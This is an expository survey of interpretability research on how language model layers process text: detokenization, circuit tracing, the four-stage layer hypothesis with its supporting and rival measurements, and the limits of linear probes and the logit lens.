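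Researchers have since become more optimistic about the neurons of ordinary models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely using MLP neurons as using the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations count separately. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied with tests of 23 open models, which found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

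Part of the earlier pessimism may have come from looking at what makes a neuron fire instead of what it then does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of a Llama model that fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Because a transformer's layers share one residual stream, the effect of a neuron's output on later layers depends less on the neuron's depth than it would in a plain CNN.

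### How a split word becomes one representation

Detokenization is the best-studied of these roles. A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", and the second and third fragments mean nothing by themselves. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, propose that the model reassembles the word at its last fragment, in roughly these steps:

1. The model looks up a separate vector for each fragment. Nothing in the vector for "appiness" indicates that "un" came before it.
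2. In the first two or three layers, attention heads at "appiness" collect information from "un" and "h". The reverse is impossible, and at "un" the word could still turn out to be "undo".
3. From about the third or fourth layer, the MLPs respond to this combination by adding a vector that represents the whole word.
4. The whole word comes to dominate the residual stream at "appiness", and later layers pay little attention to the other fragments.

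Kaplan and colleagues tested this account on four models and report the most detail for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They first compared 10,000 English words with nonwords made by shuffling the words' fragments. A simple classifier that used the model's activations at the last fragment barely distinguished words from nonwords in the first few layers, but reached 89% accuracy by layer 13. At the second-to-last fragment it reached only 61%, so the activations probably don't just reflect which fragments often occur together.

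They then tested whether the activations identify the particular word. In one test, they took words that normally have a single token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". Using a variant of the logit lens, they compared the residual stream at the last piece with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary and checked whether "cats" was the closest. This works only for words that have their own token, so for words that the tokenizer splits, they inserted the vector from the last fragment into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. If the vector represents "unhappiness", which is split into three fragments, the model should write out all three.

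| Test on Llama-2-7B | Success at the best layers | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Telling words from shuffled fragments | 89% | 13 |
| Finding the original word after an artificial split | Over 80% | About 15 |
| Finding the correct spelling after a typo | About 40% | About 15 |
| Repeating a multi-token word from one vector | 64% | 5 to 7 |

The table doesn't show a single depth at which detokenization is complete. The model can repeat a word from a vector taken about a fifth of the way through, but the closest match to a vocabulary entry comes near the middle. The tests use different words and require different things of the vector, which may be good enough for the model to use well before it resembles the word's own entry. The model failed to repeat 22.6% of the multi-token words correctly from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that it may have no stored representation of these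 words, though the prompt could also have failed to elicit one.

The best evidence for the third step comes from removing parts of the computation. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, and deleted them. This affected only about 5% of layers, but the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of MLP outputs at random made little difference. In a second experiment, the model had to name the capitals of countries whose names were split in two. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 74% after random deletions and to 41% after targeted ones. The whole-word vector therefore affects later processing, as well as being detectable by researchers.

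### What the first layer's weights show

How does an attention head at "appiness" find the right fragments? Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, answered part of this question for GPT-2 Small without running the model on any text. They could do this because the input to the first layer is known in advance. It is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position, and there are only 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions. A head's attention score depends on a product of the current vector and an earlier one, so it separates into parts:

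score = token with token + position with position + two mixed terms + earlier token alone + earlier position alone

The first part shows which pairs of tokens attract each other regardless of their positions. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and ranked the whole vocabulary by this part of the score. In head 7, " sap" came first and "Al" second, giving "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top tokens included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

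To see how general this is, they checked whether each head gives high scores to the tokens that come before a given token in a large collection of web text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, head 7 averaged 0.88 over the vocabulary, and two other heads were close to 0.8. Four of the twelve heads scored below 0.5. One of those four mostly attends to copies of the current token, which does not help join "sap" to "iens".

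The position terms also help because they favour nearby tokens, and the fragments of a word are next to each other. GPT-2 learned this preference during training, whereas a CNN's preference for neighbouring pixels is built into its design.

These weights explain only which tokens a head tends to attend to. Most words are a single token and don't need to be joined to the token before, so something has to turn off the joining for them. Kamoda and colleagues leave finding where this happens to later work. Their analysis also covers only the first layer of a small model, and the weights they examined cannot show what the MLPs do with the information they receive.

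### What happens to the original fragments

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) used linear probes to uncover an odd consequence of the fourth step. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to predict the current token or one of its neighbours from the activations at one position. They expected the last token of a name to hold information about the earlier ones, so that a probe at "Wars" could identify "Star".

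Feucht and colleagues found the reverse. At the last token of a name, the probes became much worse within the first few layers at identifying both that token and the ones before it. Other tokens, including the earlier tokens of the same names, showed no such drop. The same pattern appeared in 500 Wikipedia articles at the last token of ordinary words that had been split into several tokens. The researchers interpret the drop as a trace of the model overwriting the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name or word.

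"Erasure" here means that a linear probe can no longer read the tokens, though the information may still be there. Kaplan and colleagues got the same model, Llama-2-7B, to spell out multi-token words using only a vector from layers 5 to 7, where erasure is already well under way. The letters of "unhappiness" can still be worked out from a representation of the word.

Feucht and colleagues then used erasure to search for the words a model treats as units. Their score for a run of tokens rises when information about tokens inside the run fades between layers 1 and 9, and falls when information about tokens outside it fades. With Llama-2-7B and Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 sequences they recovered were split words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of all the split words in the text. With Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were split words or names. Erasure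 is therefore a real tendency on average, but it is a poor test of whether the model treats a particular word as a unit.

### A counterpart of edge detection, or repair?

Detokenization in language models and edge detection in vision networks both happen in early layers and combine neighbouring inputs into more useful features. They could therefore be seen as the same kind of process, the first stage of perception. Another interpretation is that detokenization only rejoins words that the tokenizer split, which has no equivalent in vision.

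There is a good case for the second interpretation. Unlike edges, which exist in the scene, the boundary between "h" and "appiness" does not exist in English. It comes from the tokenizer, whose vocabulary engineers fix before training, using an algorithm that mostly follows how often strings occur. Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. A system that read whole words would not need to undo these splits.

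The operations also differ. An edge filter computes the same small sum at every position in an image, and it works on photographs unlike any in the training data. No such sum gives the meaning of "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling", so the model must have a way to store the connection, as Feucht and colleagues point out. The third step of detokenization is therefore more like looking up a word in a dictionary than like filtering, and the deletion experiments suggest that the MLPs store these connections.

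Other findings fit the idea of repair less well. When "cats" is split into "ca" and "ts", which the tokenizer would not normally do, the model usually still recovers the word, and it sometimes recovers misspelled words too. It seems to recognise words from imperfect evidence, not just to reverse a fixed set of splits. Some of the units are also larger than words. Even if every word were one token, the model would need to combine the words in "Peter Jackson" and "break a leg", and it would need context to identify "die" as German. Llama-3 has a vocabulary four times the size of Llama-2's, so it has fewer splits to repair, but the units that Feucht and colleagues recovered from it seemed to be longer, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". If that result holds up, a model with a larger vocabulary still combines tokens, but into bigger units.

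*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) describes some of this processing as perception. To break lines in text of a fixed width, a model needs to track the number of characters since the last break, but tokens do not come with their lengths. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of successive tokens and represents the running count with a family of features, each active over part of the range. This resembles sensory processing, and the features for different counts are similar to curve detectors for different orientations. But the model has to compute the character count only because the tokenizer has already grouped the characters into tokens.

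In vision, the closest counterpart to splitting text into tokens may be splitting an image into patches for a vision transformer, which also divides the input at arbitrary places. The ViT corner detector that failed at patch edges shows that a network does not always compensate for these divisions.

Detokenization therefore seems to combine two processes. One joins fragments, mostly to undo the tokenizer's splits, and the other recognises names, phrases and words in context, which any reader of text would need to do. Neither produces features as simple as an edge, which appears in almost every object. "Unhappiness" is already specific and meaningful, so the features in a language model's early layers are more abstract than those in a vision network's early layers.

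### One circuit from input to output

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for connections between earlier and later features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which lists of neurons by layer do not show. They trained an auxiliary network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and kept the most important links. They then tested the diagram of these links by changing features in the original model.

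One of their prompts asks, in French, for the opposite of "petit" (small). The model should answer "grand". The main steps are:

1. Input features respond to the fragments of "contraire" (opposite), to "petit", and to signs that the text is French.
2. The model combines the fragments of "contraire", which activates features for the idea of an opposite. Features on "petit" represent smallness. Both groups also respond to other languages.
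3. In the middle layers, at the last token of the prompt, features for opposites lead to features for largeness.
4. Output features combine largeness with French and raise the probability of "grand".

Lindsey and colleagues changed the features for opposites, smallness and language separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a French synonym of "petit". Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the French opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym features had to be set to about six times their normal strength, so the experiment shows that these features can control the answer, but not that they do so alone.

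A broader measurement supports the same order. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model paragraphs with the same meaning in English, French and Chinese. At each layer, for each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. The overlap was low near the input and output and higher in the middle. Unlike the SoLU exploration, this measurement does not depend on picking interesting neurons. The result is good evidence that the middle layers are the most abstract, at least in the sense of being least tied to particular words.

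The circuit only partly resembles the car detector in InceptionV1, which combines windows above with wheels below. Joining the fragments of "contraire" is similar, since the fragments are parts of the word and their order matters. The output step also combines two simpler features, but French is not a part of "grand" the way a wheel is part of a car. The step from "opposite" and "small" to "large" is more like applying a rule to an input. This step also seems to work by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the tracing method cannot explain because it treats attention as fixed.

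Arithmetic gives a clearer case of building one feature from others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that particular pair, which then activates one for a sum ending in 5. The intermediate feature is necessary. Suppose a single feature tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Its input before the activation function is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so:

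input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each of two numbers and fires when the total is above zero. It should fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both of those totals must be positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the feature will fire wrongly for that pair. The model needs one step to recognise particular pairs and another to group the pairs with the same sum. Depth provides these sequential steps, which no single layer could replace.

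Many other chains of features amplify an existing concept instead of building a new one. Given a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen, an 18-layer model produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. Such amplification is much closer to iterative refinement than to a feature hierarchy.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured the average number of links between input and output in their diagrams of the 18-layer model. The average was 3.7 when each feature could write only to its own layer's output, and 2.3 when features could write to all later layers, which merges repeated features like those for Copenhagen. A strict hierarchy, with each layer building on the one before it, would produce much longer paths. Some connections skip nearly every layer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, first-layer features for an equals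 sign can directly promote simple numbers as the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The auxiliary network can also compute the right answer differently from the original model. These circuits show that language models sometimes build features in successive steps, but they cannot show how much of their depth models use this way.

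## The four-stage hypothesis for language models and its measurements

A circuit diagram covers one prompt in one model, whereas Lad and colleagues took coarse measurements of every layer in many models, averaging most of the measurements over about a million tokens of text. The effects of deleting layers, the attention patterns, the probe results and the neuron weights each changed at some depth. No single measurement showed four stages, and the four-stage hypothesis is an attempt to fit these changes into one sequence. Its credibility depends on whether each measurement detects the process that its stage is named after.

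### Deleting and swapping layers

The study covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2), ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. The text came from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. For each layer, Lad and colleagues ran the model without that layer, and then with that layer and its neighbour swapped. They did not train the models further.

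The models broke down when the first or last layer was missing or out of place. When any other layer was missing or out of place, they kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Models with more layers lost less accuracy, which would be expected even if all layers were equally useful, because one layer is a twelfth of GPT-2 Small but only a forty-eighth of GPT-2 XL.

This robustness fits poorly with a strict feature hierarchy. But deleting layers distinguishes at most three regions of a model: a fragile start, a robust middle and a fragile end. Evidence for a boundary within the middle has to come from other measurements.

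Lad and colleagues examined the swaps in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL more closely by comparing what a layer adds to the residual stream in its new position with what it and its neighbours normally add. In the region they assign to the second stage, the output of an MLP moved one place earlier was closer to the usual output of the MLP it replaced than to its own. Neighbouring layers there seem to do overlapping work, as iterative refinement would predict. The pattern changes sharply about halfway through the model. MLPs beyond that point add much the same thing in either position, and their output has little in common with that of their neighbours.

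Deleting a layer can have a small effect even if the layer does a lot. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's additions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. If layer 12 normally cancels much of what layer 11 writes, and cancels less when layer 11 is missing, then deleting layer 11 may barely change the output even though both layers were active.

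### Stage one: detokenization

The main evidence for the first stage is that attention is most local in the early layers. The share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens gradually falls with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, object that this fall is ambiguous, because later heads might be gathering information from further away or from more tokens at once. Their objection is compatible with the claim that early layers work locally, but it means the curve cannot show that later layers have stopped gathering context.

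Lad and colleagues also looked for heads that join the fragments of a word, which Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita had earlier named subjoiner heads. They built two sets of 16-token passages, one in which the last four tokens made up a single word and one in which they did not. In head 5 of layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, the word's last token clearly attended most strongly to its first token. The other set showed no such pattern.

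This is a good sign that the head responds to words and not just to nearby positions. But attention weights show where a head takes information from, not what the model then does with it. The experiments in which Kaplan and colleagues deleted whole-word vectors are better evidence that the joined word matters.

The fragility of the first layer is the weakest part of the argument. Lad and colleagues themselves treat this layer as an extension of the embedding, the table in which the model looks up each token's initial vector. If the first layer only converted each token's vector separately into a form that later layers can use, deleting it would damage the model just as badly, even though the layer had not combined any tokens.

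*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied tabular foundation models, which predict missing entries in tables of data. It found that most layers in these models can be skipped with little harm, but that the first layer is highly sensitive in most of them. Tables have no split words to rejoin, so a fragile first layer may be a general property of transformers.

### Stage two: feature engineering

For the second stage, Lad and colleagues used a test of word meaning called Word in Context. Each item has two sentences that share a word, such as "bank", and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. They trained linear probes on each layer's activations to do this task. In every model family and at every size, accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle layers and then declined.

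The models had not settled on a next token by that depth. Lad and colleagues tested this by measuring the entropy of the logit lens's predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and about 15.6 bits if all the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are equally likely. Entropy stayed high through the layers where the probes for word meaning were improving, so the middle layers seem to encode a good deal about the text before the model settles on a next token. High entropy could also mean that the output step cannot yet decode a prediction that is already there.

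Emily Cheng and colleagues also found that the middle layers stand out, using a very different method. According to the summary by Kowshik and Loftus (2024) in *Transformer Stages*, Cheng's group used the distances between neighbouring points to estimate how many independent directions the activations vary in. In five models whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the estimate was only on the order of ten, with a peak in the middle layers. At that depth, probes did worse on the surface form of the text and better on syntax and meaning. The peak was absent in untrained models and on random text.

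Both results support the claim that abstraction is highest in the middle, but they are weaker evidence about how it develops. The name "feature engineering" suggests that each layer builds new features out of older ones, but Lad and colleagues describe the features of this stage as "iteratively refined", and their swap results also suggest refinement. Either process would produce a probe that improves a little at every layer. In the terms used for image networks, there is good evidence that abstraction rises during the second stage and much weaker evidence that the features form a hierarchy.

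Lad and colleagues also compared how much attention and the MLPs add to the residual stream. The balance shifts from attention towards the MLPs as depth increases, which would make sense if models first gather context and then turn it into predictions. Csordás and colleagues call the shift gradual. In GPT-2, however, attention's contribution jumps at the very end. Lad and colleagues speculate that this happens because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and score output tokens, which forces the two ends of the model to use the same format.

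### How neurons are classed by their effect on the vocabulary

The evidence for the third and fourth stages comes largely from counting two kinds of MLP neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) identified both kinds from the weights alone in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the model's output matrix gives one number for each vocabulary token, which is roughly how much the neuron would raise or lower that token's score if nothing later in the model changed its effect.

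A prediction neuron makes a small set of related tokens much more likely and barely affects the rest, while a suppression neuron makes such a set less likely. For instance, one suppression neuron in GPT-2 lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Other neurons of these kinds act on second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers.

To sort thousands of neurons automatically, researchers use two statistics of the list of numbers. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) gives their standard definitions:

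skewness = average of ((x − μ) / σ)³

excess kurtosis = average of ((x − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here x is the effect on one token, μ is the average effect over the vocabulary and σ is the standard deviation. The fourth power makes a few extreme values count enormously, so kurtosis is high when a neuron acts on a handful of tokens. The third power keeps the sign, so skewness shows whether the extreme values are increases or decreases. Subtracting 3 sets the kurtosis of an ordinary bell curve to zero. Some invented neurons, with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, show how the two work together:

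| Effect of the neuron | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1 | 9.8 | 95 | Prediction |
| Lowers 10 tokens by 1 | −9.8 | 95 | Suppression |
| Raises 5 tokens by 1, lowers 5 others by 1 | 0 | 97 | Neither |
| Raises 500 tokens by 1, lowers the other 500 by 1 | 0 | −2 | Neither |

The third neuron has a precise effect on the prediction, but the method misses it because its increases and decreases cancel out. The counts therefore include only neurons whose effects are mainly increases or mainly decreases.

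A more serious problem affects recent models such as Qwen and Llama, which use gated neurons. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a strongly active neuron always adds its output vector. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream together. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that one of these readings can be strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts its vector. A gated neuron with a positive skew would then make the tokens it supposedly predicts less likely. For such models, researchers need to know how the neuron activates on real text as well as the sign of its skew. The neuron counts in the four-stage study include Qwen models.

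### Stage three: prediction ensembling

Lad and colleagues counted prediction neurons in 11 models. These neurons appear around the midpoint of the network, become more common until about 85% of the way through, and then decline. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that prediction and suppression neurons are mainly in the late layers of GPT-2, with suppression neurons typically coming after prediction neurons.

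Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's intermediate prediction at each layer. They measured how far it was from the final prediction with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The gap begins to close much faster at about the depth where prediction neurons become common. It closes more slowly in Phi-1 than in the other Phi models, and Phi-1 also has fewer prediction neurons.

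This is suggestive, but the two measurements aren't independent. The neuron count uses the output matrix to determine what a neuron predicts, and the logit lens uses the same matrix. If a model's layers gradually shift into a format the output matrix can decode, both measures will rise together, whether or not the prediction neurons cause the improvement. An early neuron that promotes a word in some other format would not count as a prediction neuron. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of a Llama model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

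The density of these neurons also varies widely between models. In some Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2. Models that differ this much may still go through the same stage, but they probably don't all rely equally on these neurons.

The term "ensembling" adds the claim that many such neurons combine to predict the next token. To test it, Lad and colleagues collected passages of 24 tokens, half of them followed by a token ending in "ing". They took 32 highly active prediction and suppression neurons from GPT-2 XL and trained probes to predict whether "ing" came next. Probes that used several neurons did better than any probe that used one, and some exceeded the model's own accuracy at predicting the token. The best individual neurons were suppression neurons.

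The improvement from adding neurons is weak evidence of voting. A probe with ten inputs can give nine of them zero weight, so on its training data it should do at least as well as a probe with only the best one. Almost any group of neurons with partly different information would give the same result. The comparison with the model also favors the probe, because the probe only makes a yes-or-no classification while the model selects from its whole vocabulary. The experiment does rule out the possibility that one dedicated "ing" neuron holds all of the information.

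### Stage four: sharpening or calibration

In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that these layers clear away leftover features, and add that the layers may also adjust the model's confidence. They cite two other measurements as support, but both have simpler explanations.

One measurement is the size of the vector that each layer's MLP adds to the residual stream. It grows with depth and peaks near the end in all 16 models. But the residual stream grows too, so a larger vector can be a smaller fraction of it. A vector of length 10 is 20% as long as a stream of length 50, while a vector of length 20 is only 10% as long as a stream of length 200. Csordás and colleagues measured each layer's contribution relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The relative contribution dropped sharply around the middle of the model,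 stayed low through most of the second half, and grew again in the last few layers. This still supports a distinct final stage, but the long rise in vector size before it doesn't show that later layers have more influence.

For the other measurement, Lad and colleagues copied a block of three or five consecutive layers so that the model applied it twice, and recorded the entropy of the final prediction for blocks at different depths. If late layers suppress the alternatives, applying them again should suppress the alternatives further and lower the entropy.

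Larger activations can also lower entropy, without any suppression. Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy is 1.2 bits. If a repeated block doubles every score, to 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities become 87%, 12% and 2%, and the entropy falls to about 0.6 bits. The block hasn't lowered any score, and the ranking is the same. Repeating a block with many prediction neurons could have this effect.

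The rescaling step before the output cancels any growth that affects the whole vector equally, so repetition can raise the scores only by putting a larger share of the vector's length in directions that affect them. Repetition could also bring the scores closer together. Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of neurons that change the entropy of the prediction through this rescaling. A neuron can do so by adding to directions that the output matrix largely ignores. This lengthens the vector, so rescaling shrinks the components that determine the scores. Measuring entropy alone can't distinguish these mechanisms from suppression. Repeating the block with its suppression neurons switched off would be a more direct test.

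Entropy doesn't always fall in the final layers of an unaltered model. In some Pythia models it rises, so the last layers may be reducing the confidence of an overconfident prediction. This fits an observation by Gurnee and colleagues that suppression neurons seem to activate when a token from the set they suppress is plausible but not certain. A neuron that lowers the probability of year tokens in that situation is reducing confidence more than it is removing obsolete features.

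This may be why the stage's name changed. The early versions call it "residual sharpening", while the version published at NeurIPS, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), calls it "residual calibration", which covers both increases and decreases in confidence. The new name also fits an independent result from Joshi et al. (2025), who tested several open models on multiple-choice exam questions. They found that in the later layers, the models adjust their confidence after they have already reached a decision. They also found a direction in the residual stream that could be changed to make a model's confidence more accurate without making its answers worse.

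The claims became more modest in other ways. The 2024 workshop version proposed "four universal stages" on the basis of eight models. The conference version's abstract drops "universal" and presents a "hypothesis", where an earlier abstract presented a "framework". Lad and colleagues treat the boundaries as approximate and the stages as overlapping. They also warn that averaging over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token. For example, the last fragment of "unhappiness" needs detokenization, while "the" does not. If some tokens pass through a stage early, some late and some not at all, averaging them would produce a smooth curve that doesn't describe any of them.

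### Larger models and other ways of drawing the boundaries

The largest of the 16 models is small by current standards, so the boundaries also need to be tested in larger models. Csordás and colleagues provide the best test, using Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times as large as the largest of the 16. They gave it grade-school math problems and skipped one layer at a time, only for the tokens up to a chosen point, then measured what changed at later tokens.

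Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had large effects on later tokens, while skipping one in the second half had hardly any, apart from some special layers at the very top. The second-half layers were still about as important as the others for predicting the current token. The obvious interpretation is that the first half produces information that later tokens can use through attention, and the second half mostly refines the prediction at the current token. The logit lens's predictions also begin to approach the final answer at the midpoint. These results come from only ten problems, but the change is sharp and occurs where Lad and colleagues placed the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling.

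The two research groups disagree more about what deeper models gain. If the first half of a model composes features step by step, harder problems should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues compared mathematics problems of different difficulty, and questions that require chaining different numbers of facts, and found no sign that the harder ones used more layers. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, and layers at the same percentage of depth matched best. This supports describing stages by percentage of depth and suggests that the larger model spreads the same stages over more layers instead of adding new ones.

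Gerstner and Schütze studied 12 models with up to 9 billion weights and compared what each neuron detects with what it writes. If a neuron detects signs that the next word will be "review", it can strengthen that signal, which they call enrichment, or weaken it, which they call depletion. Enrichment is more common in the early and middle layers, while depletion tends to be more common in later layers. They suggest that enrichment neurons belong to the feature engineering stage and depletion neurons to residual sharpening.

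Csordás and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in Llama 3.1 70B, where much of the first half of the layers tends to erase what is already in the residual stream and the second half strengthens it. But the two studies measured different things. Gerstner and Schütze counted every neuron equally, using only its weights and without running any text. Csordás and colleagues measured the combined output of attention and the MLP on real problems, where a few strongly active components can outweigh everything else. A late layer could therefore contain many depletion neurons and still mostly reinforce the leading prediction.

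*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proposes a rival account with different boundaries and three phases, called mix, compress and refine. Early layers spread attention broadly. In the middle layers, many heads put most of their attention on a single token, a pattern known as an attention sink, and so move little information. At the same depth, one token's vector becomes far larger than the others. Late layers bring the vectors back to similar sizes and attend to particular positions. The compress phase begins where the very large vector appears and ends where it disappears.

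"Compression" in the middle layers and the peak in dimensionality that Cheng and colleagues found there can both be correct, because they are measured differently. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that one very large vector is enough to make a set of activations count as compressed on its measure, however varied the other vectors are. Cheng's estimate instead uses distances between neighbouring points. The three-phase account agrees with the four-stage one about what the layers do, in that the middle layers are best for tasks that need the meaning of a text, and predicting the next token benefits from all of the layers.

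The compression phase also depends on the model's design. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found no clear compression phase in models with gated attention, where a head can reduce its output without needing an attention sink. At least some of the signs researchers use to locate stages are therefore side effects of one architecture.

Looped models, which apply the same block of layers several times, can be used to test whether a layer's stage depends on how many steps came before it. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues examined four of them in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026). In most, each pass through the block repeated the sequence of stages found in a comparable ordinary model. Two of these models, Ouro and Parcae, had learned the sequence from scratch. In Ouro, the early layers of later passes turned a nearly finished prediction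 back into a form that the output step could not easily decode, and the rest of the pass then refined it again. A layer near the start of the block can therefore do early-stage work even when it runs as the thirtieth step.

The fourth model, Huginn, has a pattern of attention unlike that of any ordinary model in the comparison. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to the rescaling of its residual stream at every layer, which prevents very large vectors from forming. Huginn's middle representations still improved over roughly the first ten passes, as measured by probes trained to answer science questions.

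## Probes and output readouts, layer by layer

Researchers testing the four-stage hypothesis read layers with linear probes, such as those Lad and colleagues trained to tell word senses apart, and with the logit lens. Both methods can give misleading results, and researchers have since developed controls for probes and two alternatives to the logit lens.

### What a probe can and cannot show

For each layer, a linear probe computes

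probabilities = softmax(W·h + b)

where h is the layer's activations. Researchers fit W and b to labelled examples, then measure accuracy on new ones.

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Large networks can fit even random labels for ImageNet photographs, so a probe with enough inputs may simply memorise its training examples, as Alain and Bengio warn. They also put probes in a small CNN for recognising handwritten digits while its weights were still random, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% over the layers. Random filters followed by a nonlinear function make digits easier to tell apart, so some of the improvement with depth may not come from training the network.

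In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for memorisation. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "walked" might always have label 3 and "jumped" always label 1. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its number. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, use the control to calculate a probe's selectivity:

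selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe for past tense scores 95% and its control scores 45%, the selectivity is 50 points. If the control scores 90%, the selectivity is only 5 points, and the probe's accuracy is very little evidence that the layer encodes tense.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the network contains the information, which it may never use. For example, Hermann and colleagues' probes recovered an object's shape from networks that classified images by texture. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

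### Class accuracy in image classifiers

Alain and Bengio trained a probe after each of the 16 residual blocks of a ResNet-50 to predict an image's ImageNet category. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel (the output of one filter across the image) into a single number. A probe on the raw pixels was right 1% of the time.

| Blocks | Channels | Probe accuracy, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
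| 1 to 3 | 256 | 6% to 12% |
| 4 to 7 | 512 | 13% to 24% |
| 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 23% to 49% |
| 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 59% to 69% |

Accuracy rises at every block except the eighth, where it falls by a point. Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising because the training objective measures only the network's final answer, not how well the middle layers separate the categories.

Accuracy rises steadily, but most of the improvement comes in the second half of the network. Halfway through, the probe is right 23% of the time. Later probes have up to eight times as many inputs, which could inflate their scores, but this can't be the main explanation because accuracy barely changed the first two times the number of channels doubled. Pooling may lower the early layers' scores, however, because it preserves how strongly an edge filter responded but not where, and an outline depends on where the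 edges are.

These results fit the standard account of image networks, but iterative refinement would produce a steady climb too.

### Syntax and meaning in BERT

The best-known probing result for language models concerns BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick, 2019) probed the model for several kinds of linguistic information. The title refers to older language software, which analysed a sentence in fixed steps. BERT's layers seemed to follow the same order: parts of speech, then sentence structure, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (whom "she" refers to).

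Tenney and colleagues used two measures of where a task belongs. For the first, they trained a probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers and let training choose the weights. The average position is

centre of gravity = sum of (layer number × weight of that layer)

For the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score:

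expected layer = sum of (layer number × gain at that layer) ÷ total gain

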